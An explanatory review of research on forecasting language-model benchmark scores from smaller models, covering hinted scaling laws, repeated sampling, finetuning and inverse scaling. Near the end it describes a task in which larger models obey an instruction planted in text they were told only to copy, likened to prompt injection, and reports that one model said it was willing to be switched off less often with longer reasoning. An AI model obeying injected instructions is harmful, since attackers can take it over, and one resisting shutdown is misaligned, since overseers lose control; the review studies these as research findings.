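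Bhagia and colleagues had already dropped Winogrande and one other test from the main forecast because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily. They also scored the tests by comparing the probabilities of the full text of each answer. This suits small models, because models learn to answer with a letter, as in an ordinary exam, only once they have several billion parameters. Both choices are sensible, but like OpenAI's exclusions, they restrict the forecast to material on which small models already show a trend.

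The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on the size of the ladder of smaller models and the choice of intermediate measure. With a ladder that used 0.1% of the smaller target's compute instead of 3.2%, the error on MMLU rose from about 1% of the true score to about 12%. Replacing task loss with loss on ordinary web text reduced the error for the larger target on ARC-Challenge from 17.5% of the true score to 3.9%, but increased the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5%. Someone forecasting the scores of a model that does not exist yet would have no sure way to know which measure to use.

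### Why the wrong answers matter

Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the right answer, but whether the model gets a multiple-choice question right also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. This is an important reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the right answer out of four. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has all of it.

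The effect can disrupt a perfectly regular trend. In the following example, three models of increasing size answer the same question. The probabilities add up to much less than 100% because a language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, not only the four options.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Strongest wrong answer | 1% | 6% | 7% |
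| Other two answers together | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Right answer's share of the four | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Mark | right | wrong | right |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, yet the mark goes from right to wrong and back again.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of open models and a dozen multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by the log probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when scored by the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's apparent jumps, did not restore the lost predictability.

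Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these ups and downs need not cancel out, even over thousands of questions. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the mark may or may not change, depending on how close each wrong answer is to becoming more probable than the right one.

In principle, a forecaster could predict the probability of every option of every question. Wrong answers tend to gain probability along with right ones, perhaps because larger models are better at identifying plausible answers. But among questions with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler method, a task loss that accounts for all the options, but their forecast errors on MMLU rose to between 18% and 20% of the true score.

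Their original method still predicted the MMLU score to within a point, so a total can be predictable even when results on single questions are not. If the probability of wrong answers varies with that of right ones in much the same way in small and large models, the S-shaped curve already accounts for it. The forecast fails when this relationship changes at model sizes the forecaster has not tested.

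### Easy and hard questions that move in opposite directions

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) describes a change of this kind. Wu and Lo gave the 14,042 questions of MMLU to 56 models and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured difficulty by how well models did on a question, using only models too small to have reached the point at which overall scores start to rise sharply.

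On the hardest questions, performance fell at first as training compute grew, and rose later. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again. For a long stretch the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. Overall scores began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions started rising again. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in six tests, including the BIG-bench arithmetic test that featured in the dispute over sudden jumps.

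To explain the results on hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to solve a simpler problem that leads to the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question asked which way heat does flow. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows.

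Some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo ranked them by the scores of the same small models whose curves they then drew. Suppose none of these models can beat chance, but medium-sized ones put more probability on one option than tiny ones do. Questions on which that option happened to be right would end up in the easy group, and the others in the hard group, so the two curves would move apart although no model had become better at answering. The paper's example of an easy question asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and smaller models gave 44%, 30%, 17% and 9% to options A, B, C and D. A bias towards earlier letters might have produced the same numbers, which gives some reason for suspicion.

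Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, sorts the questions into three groups by difficulty. It fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, using only models below the take-off point, then extends both and takes their midpoint as the forecast for the whole test. A straight line fitted to the same models converts this forecast into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted the coming rise, while an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the small models' overall accuracy did not.

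Nobody could have used the method in quite this form before the rise, because the researchers picked the take-off point by hand from a graph that included the larger models. They also chose the shapes of the curves, a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions, to suit the pattern they had seen. High-degree polynomials can swing wildly outside the range of the data. On MMLU, the curve for easy questions came out too high and the one for hard questions too low, and averaging them cancelled part of the error. Still, splitting a test by difficulty takes almost no extra work, and it can reveal changes in scores on easy and hard questions when the average stays flat.

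### How often such forecasts succeed

Forecasts of average scores over many tasks have been more accurate than forecasts of scores on single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, covers models of 36 sizes, with training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. Owen hid the results of the models with the most compute, fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the hidden results. For the overall scores on MMLU and on a hard selection of BIG-bench tasks, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 points on average. For single BIG-bench tasks, more than half of the predictions had errors below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Errors grew with the size of the increase in compute, and the curve had to be fitted to models that had already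 begun to improve.

An average score, like overall loss, can change smoothly as models grow while scores on individual tasks jump. The average is useful to a company deciding whether a larger model is worth its cost, but less useful to an evaluator worried about one ability.

The best-known estimate for single tasks is less favourable than Owen's. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). The earlier paper had fitted a scaling law to average performance and left predicting individual tasks to future work. Lourie and colleagues plotted performance on each task against loss and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

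The 39% is a strict count because it includes only tasks that closely follow one simple curve. Scores on some of the others also improved with scale, but too noisily or abruptly to fit that curve. The figure also depends on the models and on details of the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those from DataDecide, a public collection of small models trained on different bodies of text. Of the ten tests in both sets of results, three showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first set of models but improved smoothly in DataDecide, which used a version with more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. A clean trend in one developer's models is therefore weak evidence that another developer will see the same trend, and a trend may be missing only because of how the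 experiment was set up.

The choice of text used to measure loss can also mislead researchers. On a conversational question-answering test, one training dataset appeared better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code.

Forecasts also become less stable as the gap in compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve GSM8K word problems. The fitted curve's constants stabilized only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval succeeded across a thousandfold gap, but only on the problems OpenAI had kept.

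Some forecasts fail because researchers have tuned the small models poorly, which can hide a real trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the settings chosen before training, such as how much the parameters change at each step. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they saw no consistent trend in loss across sizes. With 64 combinations they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

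Better tuning solves only part of the problem. When the researchers fitted curves to separate samples of well-tuned runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged when extended much further. They also concede that a reliable law for loss does not provide a reliable law for test scores. They recommend using small experiments to compare model designs trained on the same text, where lower loss usually means better scores, but not to predict what a large model will be able to do.

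### Predicting accuracy in one step

Krajewski and colleagues attribute part of the poor record to the two-step method, in which an error in predicted loss carries over into predicted accuracy, as it did on the ARC tests. They compared this method with their own curve, which links accuracy directly to compute, on models they had trained. The direct curve missed by an average of 1.5 points across their tests, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7 points.

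Bhagia and colleagues had reached a different conclusion, because merging their two steps into a single formula made predictions for the smaller target worse on four of the eight tests. The results may disagree because the merged formula has seven constants to estimate and the direct curve has only two, which can be estimated much more reliably from a handful of small models. The direct curve also only had to predict scores for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, compared with about 80 and 200 times for the ladder, so its better accuracy does not show that it would be more accurate over larger gaps in compute.

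Removing a step does not help either when the smaller models score no better than guessing. Krajewski and colleagues report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which depends on the test and the training text. When they trained the same kind of model on web pages alone, its scores on the programming and mathematics tests stayed at the level of guessing, so there was no curve to fit. Their results also cover only models fresh from initial training. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, which can change its scores in ways the curve does not predict.

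### Scoring models on an expert's solution

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) try to get information from models that cannot yet solve the problems. They show the model a complete expert solution and record how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. A model that would never find the solution alone may still give a high probability to the crucial steps once it has read the earlier ones. The approach resembles giving a model hints, except that the model does not have to produce an answer.

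The researchers calculate 80 measures from these records. One is the share of tokens for which the expert's choice was among the model's five most likely, with common tokens counting for more. Others give more weight to rare tokens, or to places where the model was unsure. In the main experiments, the "experts" were other AI models, mostly much larger ones, and the researchers kept their solutions even when they reached a wrong answer.

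They first used the measures to rank 18 models on six demanding tests, including olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They chose a combination of measures using results from four of the tests and used it to rank the models on the other two. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss on web text. In a second experiment, they tried to pick the better of two bodies of training text for a model with a billion parameters. Using models that took about 1/100,000 of that model's compute, they chose correctly more than 85% of the time. To do as well with ordinary test scores, a developer would need about 10,000 times as much compute.

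In the third experiment, Patel and colleagues used snapshots from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps. The new method's average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. Most of the gain came from a few tests, such as HellaSwag, where the new method missed by 0.3 points and the loss curve by 9.4. But the new method was the most accurate of the three on only five of the ten tests, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exactly right.

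This forecast was made within a single training run, so it does not show that the method works from small models to large ones. The ten tests were also fairly easy. On the six demanding tests, the researchers extrapolated their own measures over about a fourfold increase in compute, but they did not forecast accuracy. They also did not try the method on tasks in which a model works as an agent, where many sequences of actions may succeed and a competent model may not predict the one an expert chose. The method also requires a written solution to every problem, so it can be used on olympiad questions but not on problems that nobody has solved.

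## Making hard problems easier by degrees

When every small model scores near zero on a test, a forecaster can change the problems instead of the scoring. Patel and colleagues showed models a complete solution and measured how well they predicted it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University give the model only part of a solution and let it finish the problem. They vary the amount of help, fit one curve to all the results, and use it to predict what a larger model would score with no help.

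Others had already obtained a measurable signal from tasks on which models score near zero by shrinking the problem, allowing thousands of attempts, or giving small models extra training. Like hints, these methods derive the easy version from the hard task itself, so the forecaster does not have to find separate easy questions and hope that they require the same ability. The forecaster still has to assume that the growth in scores with model size on the easier version carries over to the original.

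### Three kinds of hint

The hint level, *H*, measures how much help the model gets, and *H* = 0 is the ordinary test. The simplest hint, truncation, puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt, so at *H* = 0.3 the model sees the first 30%. Masking blanks out words at random throughout the solution, leaving 30% of the words visible at *H* = 0.3.

The third method, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives each candidate a score, called a logit, which determines that token's probability. Logit mixing adds the two models' scores,

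combined score = model's score + H × teacher's score,

and draws the next token from the result. At *H* = 0 the tested model works alone, and at very high values the teacher decides everything. In the main experiment, the teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had the reference solution in its prompt.

The three methods affect scores differently. Accuracy rises steadily as masking hides fewer words, but with truncation it hardly changes until the model has seen most of the solution.

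### Reading the curve at zero

Van Adrichem and colleagues fit a single S-shaped curve to every combination of model and hint level,

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B)/(1 + e^(−z))), with z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃.

*C* is the logarithm of training compute (or of the number of parameters), *F* is the score of models at the floor, and *A* and *B* are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve. Compute and hints are terms in the same sum, so a given hint always has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor.

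Suppose that the floor is zero, the ceiling is 100%, each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to *z*, and a full hint adds 6. A third of a hint then raises *z* as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If *z* is −6 for a model trained with 10^20 FLOP and given no hint, the curve gives these scores.

| | 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.2% | 2% | 50% |
| Half hint | 5% | 27% | 95% |
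| Full hint | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

Without hints, the two smaller models would both score near zero on a short test, but with hints their scores clearly differ. The gap between the two models at the same hint level shows how much extra compute improves performance, and the gap between one model's scores at different hint levels shows how much hints improve it. The forecaster can then set *H* to zero and *C* to the larger model's compute to get a forecast of 50%.

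This works only if the rate at which hints substitute for compute stays the same from small models with hints to large ones without. To check this, the researchers drew lines through the combinations of compute and hint level that gave equal accuracy. The lines were roughly parallel for truncation and masking. For logit mixing, they were also almost straight. The single curve, with six constants, missed the measured scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points on average. Separate curves for each model and each hint level, which needed 42 to 102 constants per family, missed by 1.6 to 1.8.

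### How good the forecasts were

The cleanest test used Delphi, a series of open models built with one training recipe. The largest took 10^23 FLOP to train and solved 25.9% of GSM8K's word problems without help. Every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP solved 2% or fewer. The researchers used logit mixing to give hints to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, and forecast the largest model's score to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Including models of up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the largest model's compute, only reduced the error to 12 points.

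That accuracy depended on repeating the small training runs with different random seeds. The error, averaged over nine choices of which small models to include, was 3.3 points with several runs at each level of compute and 10.2 points with one run.

Truncation and masking need no teacher, but neither was reliable alone on Delphi. When the gap in compute was more than tenfold, masking forecasts were much too low and truncation forecasts were much too high, so the researchers averaged the two. As with Wu and Lo's Slice-and-Sandwich method, some of the average's accuracy comes from errors that happen to cancel.

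They also used the averaged forecast to predict how finished assistants from the Qwen and Gemma families would score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would score near 100% on AIME. It scored 12%, so the curve was off by 88 points, while the hinted forecast was off by 3. Across all the families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

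The standard curve is a weak baseline here, because a curve fitted to near-zero scores can end up almost anywhere. But a two-step forecast through loss did no better. When the researchers fitted both steps to small Delphi models, the forecast was close to zero for all the larger ones, because the step from loss to accuracy was also fitted to near-zero scores. Delphi's overall loss, however, was very predictable. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, Delphi's developers forecast the largest model's loss to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the compute needed to train it.

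A real forecast might go less well than these tests suggest. The researchers chose the shape of their curve after looking at results from whole model families, including the largest models. They also left out of their main results the cases in which every model in a family scored zero on the ordinary test, which they consider trivial to predict. An evaluator would want to see those cases, because they could show whether the method predicts rises that never come.

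### Hints that tell a forecaster nothing

Some ways of making a test easier are useless for forecasting. Van Adrichem and colleagues give the example of a hint that submits the right answer for the model with probability *H* and otherwise leaves the model to try. If the model's ordinary accuracy is *a*, its new score is H + (1 − H)a. Two models that both score zero without help will both score exactly *H* with it, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. The researchers prove that such scores add no information beyond the ordinary scores. A useful hint has to leave some work that the stronger of two weak models will do better.

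For this reason, they had an AI model rewrite the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam solutions to leave out the final answer. They were less strict with GSM8K, where they removed the line that states the answer but blanked out the answer elsewhere in the working only when truncating solutions. A masked solution could therefore still contain the answer.

Hints can also rank models in the wrong order. With logit mixing on AIME, smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes beat larger ones because their next-token predictions were less confident, which gave the teacher more influence over the output. When student and teacher preferred different tokens, the mixture favoured the teacher's choice 51% of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter student and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's scores largely removed the problem, though the researchers devised that fix after seeing the problem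 in their results.

Truncation mostly kept the order. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked seven weak models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME without hints. One attempt per problem with a hint recovered the true ranking about as well as five attempts without one. But the ranking was much less accurate when models saw the whole solution.

The researchers say their main limitation is a shortage of suitable models. Only Delphi was built as a series for studying scale, so they cannot tell how much of the error on other model families comes from the method. They also need a correct solution with readable reasoning for every problem, and they expect it to get harder to find problems that have such solutions but that leading models have not already mastered. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, stronger AI models wrote the solutions. A developer whose next model will be the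 strongest in the world may have no stronger model to write solutions to the problems that matter most.

### Small boards and large ones

In some tasks, a forecaster can adjust the difficulty directly. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game by playing against itself.

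Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, which are calculated from match results. As training compute increased, the best rating achieved on each board stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Enlarging the board shifted and stretched this curve in a regular way. Adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needed roughly 2,400 times as much as a 5×5 board. Curves fitted only to small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more small boards to the fit.

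Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that board size has the same role in this law as hint level has in theirs. The experiment took only about 500 hours of training on a single graphics processor and another 100 for the matches. But it needed a separate set of networks for each board size, and an existing program that could play perfectly up to 9×9 to fix the top of the scale.

Jones warns that the smooth trends may be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from compute in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, but that does not test whether performance on small boards predicts performance on large ones. A bigger obstacle is that few tasks have a setting, like board size, that raises difficulty without changing the rules.

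### Sampling until something works

A forecaster can also leave the problem unchanged and allow far more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this with PassUntil, a method they present in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They let a model try each problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimate its success rate as successes divided by attempts. The method detected success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that would score zero on an ordinary test.

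The researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of one with 2.4 billion. Their curve had the same form as OpenAI's for GPT-4, but used the number of parameters instead of compute. On the HumanEval programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. Such a close match was probably partly luck, because a simpler fit to the same test predicted 6.6%. On a task where models name a film from a row of emojis, the forecast was 0.31% and the result was 0.26%. The target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit, so these results are weak evidence of how well longer extrapolations would work.

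Repeated sampling assumes that someone can check every attempt easily and that a model cannot succeed by guessing, which rules out multiple-choice tests. The number of attempts needed rises steeply as success becomes rarer, and a model with a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem needs 10,000 attempts on average to solve it once. That is manageable for a short program, but van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at one simulated network attack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Stopping at the first success also overestimates low success rates on average. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the average estimate will be about seven in 1,000.

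Even precise measurements of small models can give a poor forecast. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which models had to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster with model size than the curve allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that a model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that one which contributes little in small models can improve faster with size and come to contribute the most. They could fit a curve to this pattern afterwards but could not predict it.

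The number of attempts can also serve as a hint level. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that changing this number affects how accurately fitted curves extrapolate to models trained with more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their own curve using the number of attempts instead of hints. Its forecasts were generally better than standard ones but worse than those from partial solutions.

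### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, change the model instead of the problem. They finetune small models that score no better than chance, training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. With more finetuning examples, this happens at an even smaller scale.

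They describe a model's score as

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0),

where *B* is the floor, *A* is the slope after take-off, and *E* is the loss at which take-off begins. They then model how *E* changes with the number of training examples *D*,

E = k(log D)^α + C,

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. To forecast the take-off for ordinary models, they reduce *D* to the handful of examples in a normal prompt. As with hints, they measure the effect of different amounts of help and extrapolate to almost none.

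When fitted to models with 3 billion parameters, the method predicted the loss at which larger models would take off on four tests, to within 0.1 units. The researchers then left out the more advanced small models to see how early a forecast could succeed. They could predict the take-off on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but needed about half on the other two tests. The hinted forecast for GSM8K reached much further ahead, though it used different models and predicted a score instead of a take-off point.

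Finetuning requires access to the models' parameters, many training runs, and solved examples. MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned on its test questions and measured performance on a separate set. The method also assumes that finetuning brings forward the same take-off in performance that a larger scale would produce. Snell and colleagues do not know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. They doubt that the method will work as well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

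Their most ambitious forecast concerns APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The best Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that the performance of models trained in the same way would start to rise sharply at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that size to test the prediction.

### Giving agents a head start

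Van Adrichem and colleagues tested hints only on problems that a model answers in a single response. For agents, they suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Before They Can Solve* with ten models that have had only their initial training and cannot yet use tools reliably enough to complete a software task. They take successful runs by stronger agents and find the first step after which the software passes its tests. They then give the weaker model everything before that step and check whether any of its attempts to continue passes the tests.

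With 16 attempts per task, the ranking of the ten models correlated at 0.95 with their ranking on real software repairs after further training. Ranking them by HumanEval score gave a correlation of −0.39. Yu and colleagues ranked the models but did not forecast their scores. Their test also starts so near the end of a task that it shows little about whether a model could have reached that point by itself.

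Earlier attempts to estimate agents' success from partial runs give reason for caution. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested a method that divides a task into milestones, starts the agent at each one in turn, and multiplies the success rates. The estimates were consistently too low, and for seven of ten tasks the true success rate was outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. Agents sometimes reached the right answer by skipping or reordering milestones, and the method did not account for this.

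A second method, in which an expert picks the first useful action from a list of the model's suggestions, did even worse. It at least halves the estimated chance of success at every step, even when the model's first suggestion is good. On a ten-step task where almost any action would work, the agent would nearly always succeed, but the method would put its chance of success below 0.1%.

A hinted scaling law would not have to multiply stages in this way, because it estimates the value of a hint from the results. But it could still have a problem that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises about milestones: prepared starting points may not resemble the situations an agent reaches by itself. For example, a stronger model's half-finished work may contain none of the mistakes that the weaker model would have made by then.

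## Tasks on which stronger models do worse

Hinted scaling laws, like other curves that researchers fit to small models, assume that larger models will do better on the task. On some tasks, larger models do worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest they held to find such tasks.

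### The contest

Contestants submitted at least 300 questions of one type, an argument for why the task mattered, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organisers then ran the questions on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that contestants could not use, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The organisers also paid workers to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, because marking wrong answers as right can produce inverse scaling. Most of the questions were easy for people, and on every winning task the workers agreed with the contestants' answers at least 98% of the time.

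Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize of $20,000 or the grand prize of $100,000, largely because the tasks did not show convincingly that such failures would matter in real use. Contestants searched specifically for these tasks, so the number of winners does not indicate how common inverse scaling is.

### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by likely cause. In four of them, memorised text seemed to override the model's instructions. One requires a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but larger models are more likely to finish it with "fonder". Four other tasks contain an easier question that a model can mistake for the real one. When asked whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon, larger models tend to choose the dog, as if the "not" were missing.

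On one task, larger models seem to imitate human mistakes. An example question asks whether "John has no pet" follows from "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John has no dog". It does, but people often get this form of argument wrong, and so did the larger models. Smaller models scored close to 100%, but this is weak evidence that they could reason, because the right answer to every question was "yes".

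In the last two tasks, the prompt contains solved examples that are correct but misleading. The better known of these tasks is hindsight neglect. In one question, David plays a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins $5. The model is asked whether playing was the right decision. The correct answer is no, because the game loses 0.94 × $50 − 0.06 × $5 = $46.70 on average. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet paid off and every bad bet lost, so a model could learn from them to judge a bet either by its expected value or by its outcome.

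Every test question sets these two rules against each other. A model that judges by the outcome will get all of them wrong, while one that guesses will get half of them right. As a simplification, suppose that a model uses expected value on a share *v* of the questions, uses the outcome on a share *r*, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is then

score = 50% + (v − r)/2.

Scores will fall as models get larger if they learn to spot the pattern in the examples before they learn to work out the value of a bet. A model that always guesses scores 50%, but so does one that follows the pattern half the time and the bet's value the other half. An evaluator could tell them apart by adding bets that turned out as expected, on which both rules give the right answer. The guesser would still score 50% on these, but the other model would score 100%. Unlike a score at chance, a score well below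 chance shows that the model has learned something, even if it is the wrong rule.

### Curves that turn back up

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Scores rose throughout on one task and still fell on the other four. The table shows the share of questions each model got right on four of the 11 tasks.

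| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | 47% | 20% | 45% | 88% |
| John's pet (logic) | 100% | 0% | 58% | 76% |
| Altered quotes | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% |
| Redefined symbols | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% |

A forecast of performance on hindsight neglect based on only the two smallest models would have been badly wrong. A straight line through their scores, plotted against the logarithm of training compute, reaches zero before the largest model's compute, yet that model scored 88%. According to McKenzie and colleagues, OpenAI's models showed a similar reversal, with accuracy falling across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and then jumping to 100% with GPT-4. They are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models, but anyone forecasting its score in advance would have had only those models' falling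 scores to go on, and would have expected GPT-4 to do worse.

The largest model may not have mastered a task even when the curve is U-shaped. On altered quotes, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Each curve has only four models, so its shape can depend on a single result. An early version of the paper by Wei and colleagues undercounted the U-shaped tasks because Wei had accidentally swapped the 62-billion-parameter model's scores on two of them.

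Wei and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because small models can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models do the real one. This is close to Wu and Lo's explanation of why scores on hard exam questions fall before they rise. Wei and colleagues call their own explanation speculative and did not test it experimentally. If it is right, a forecaster who can identify the easier task has some reason to expect scores to recover, but still can't tell at what model size they will.

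McKenzie and colleagues thought recovery was plausible for tasks with misleading examples or an easier lookalike, and harder to predict for tasks involving memorised text or human mistakes. GPT-4's results fit this only partly. It did well on hindsight neglect and badly on altered quotes, as one might expect, but it also scored almost perfectly on the logic task, where they had attributed models' poor performance to imitation of human mistakes.

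### Trends that turn for the worse

An improving trend can also reverse, as it did on one of the winning tasks. The task asks a model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. The last sentence contains an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarfs. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to copy reliably, and then got worse as larger models began to obey the planted instruction. Some of the worst results came from large models that developers had trained further to follow instructions.

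Attackers use the same trick, known as prompt injection, to take control of AI systems that read web pages or email. The skill that improved the early scores, following what the prompt asks, probably also caused the later decline. An evaluator who had tested only models below 10^21 FLOP would have seen steady improvement on a task relevant to security, and might have expected larger models to be safer.

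So a trend fitted to small models can have the wrong sign, and so can a new trend fitted after the first one reverses. The sign can also depend on the prompt. On the questions with an added "not", the largest PaLM model scored 40%, slightly below the smallest. After Wei and colleagues gave the models one solved example with its reasoning written out, the largest scored 89% and the smallest 54%. A single solved example without reasoning made all four remaining inverse trends flat or U-shaped. Forecasting how a larger model will behave in use therefore also requires predicting how people will prompt it.

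### Longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by training them to reason at length before answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes the same model less accurate. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In one set of experiments, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In another, they left the amount to the model, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

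Their simplest task begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant code or statements about probability, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. They also measured how often models said they were willing to be switched off. The table gives some of the larger effects, and one in the opposite direction.

| Task | Model | Who set the length | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
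|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | researchers | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, five irrelevant statements | DeepSeek R1 | model | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | researchers | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Willing to be switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | researchers | 60% | 47% |
| Willing to be switched off | o3 | researchers | 72% | 76% |

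Comparing a model's own short and long answers is weak evidence that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already likely to be wrong. DeepSeek R1's steep fall in accuracy appeared only in that comparison. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is stronger, since its accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

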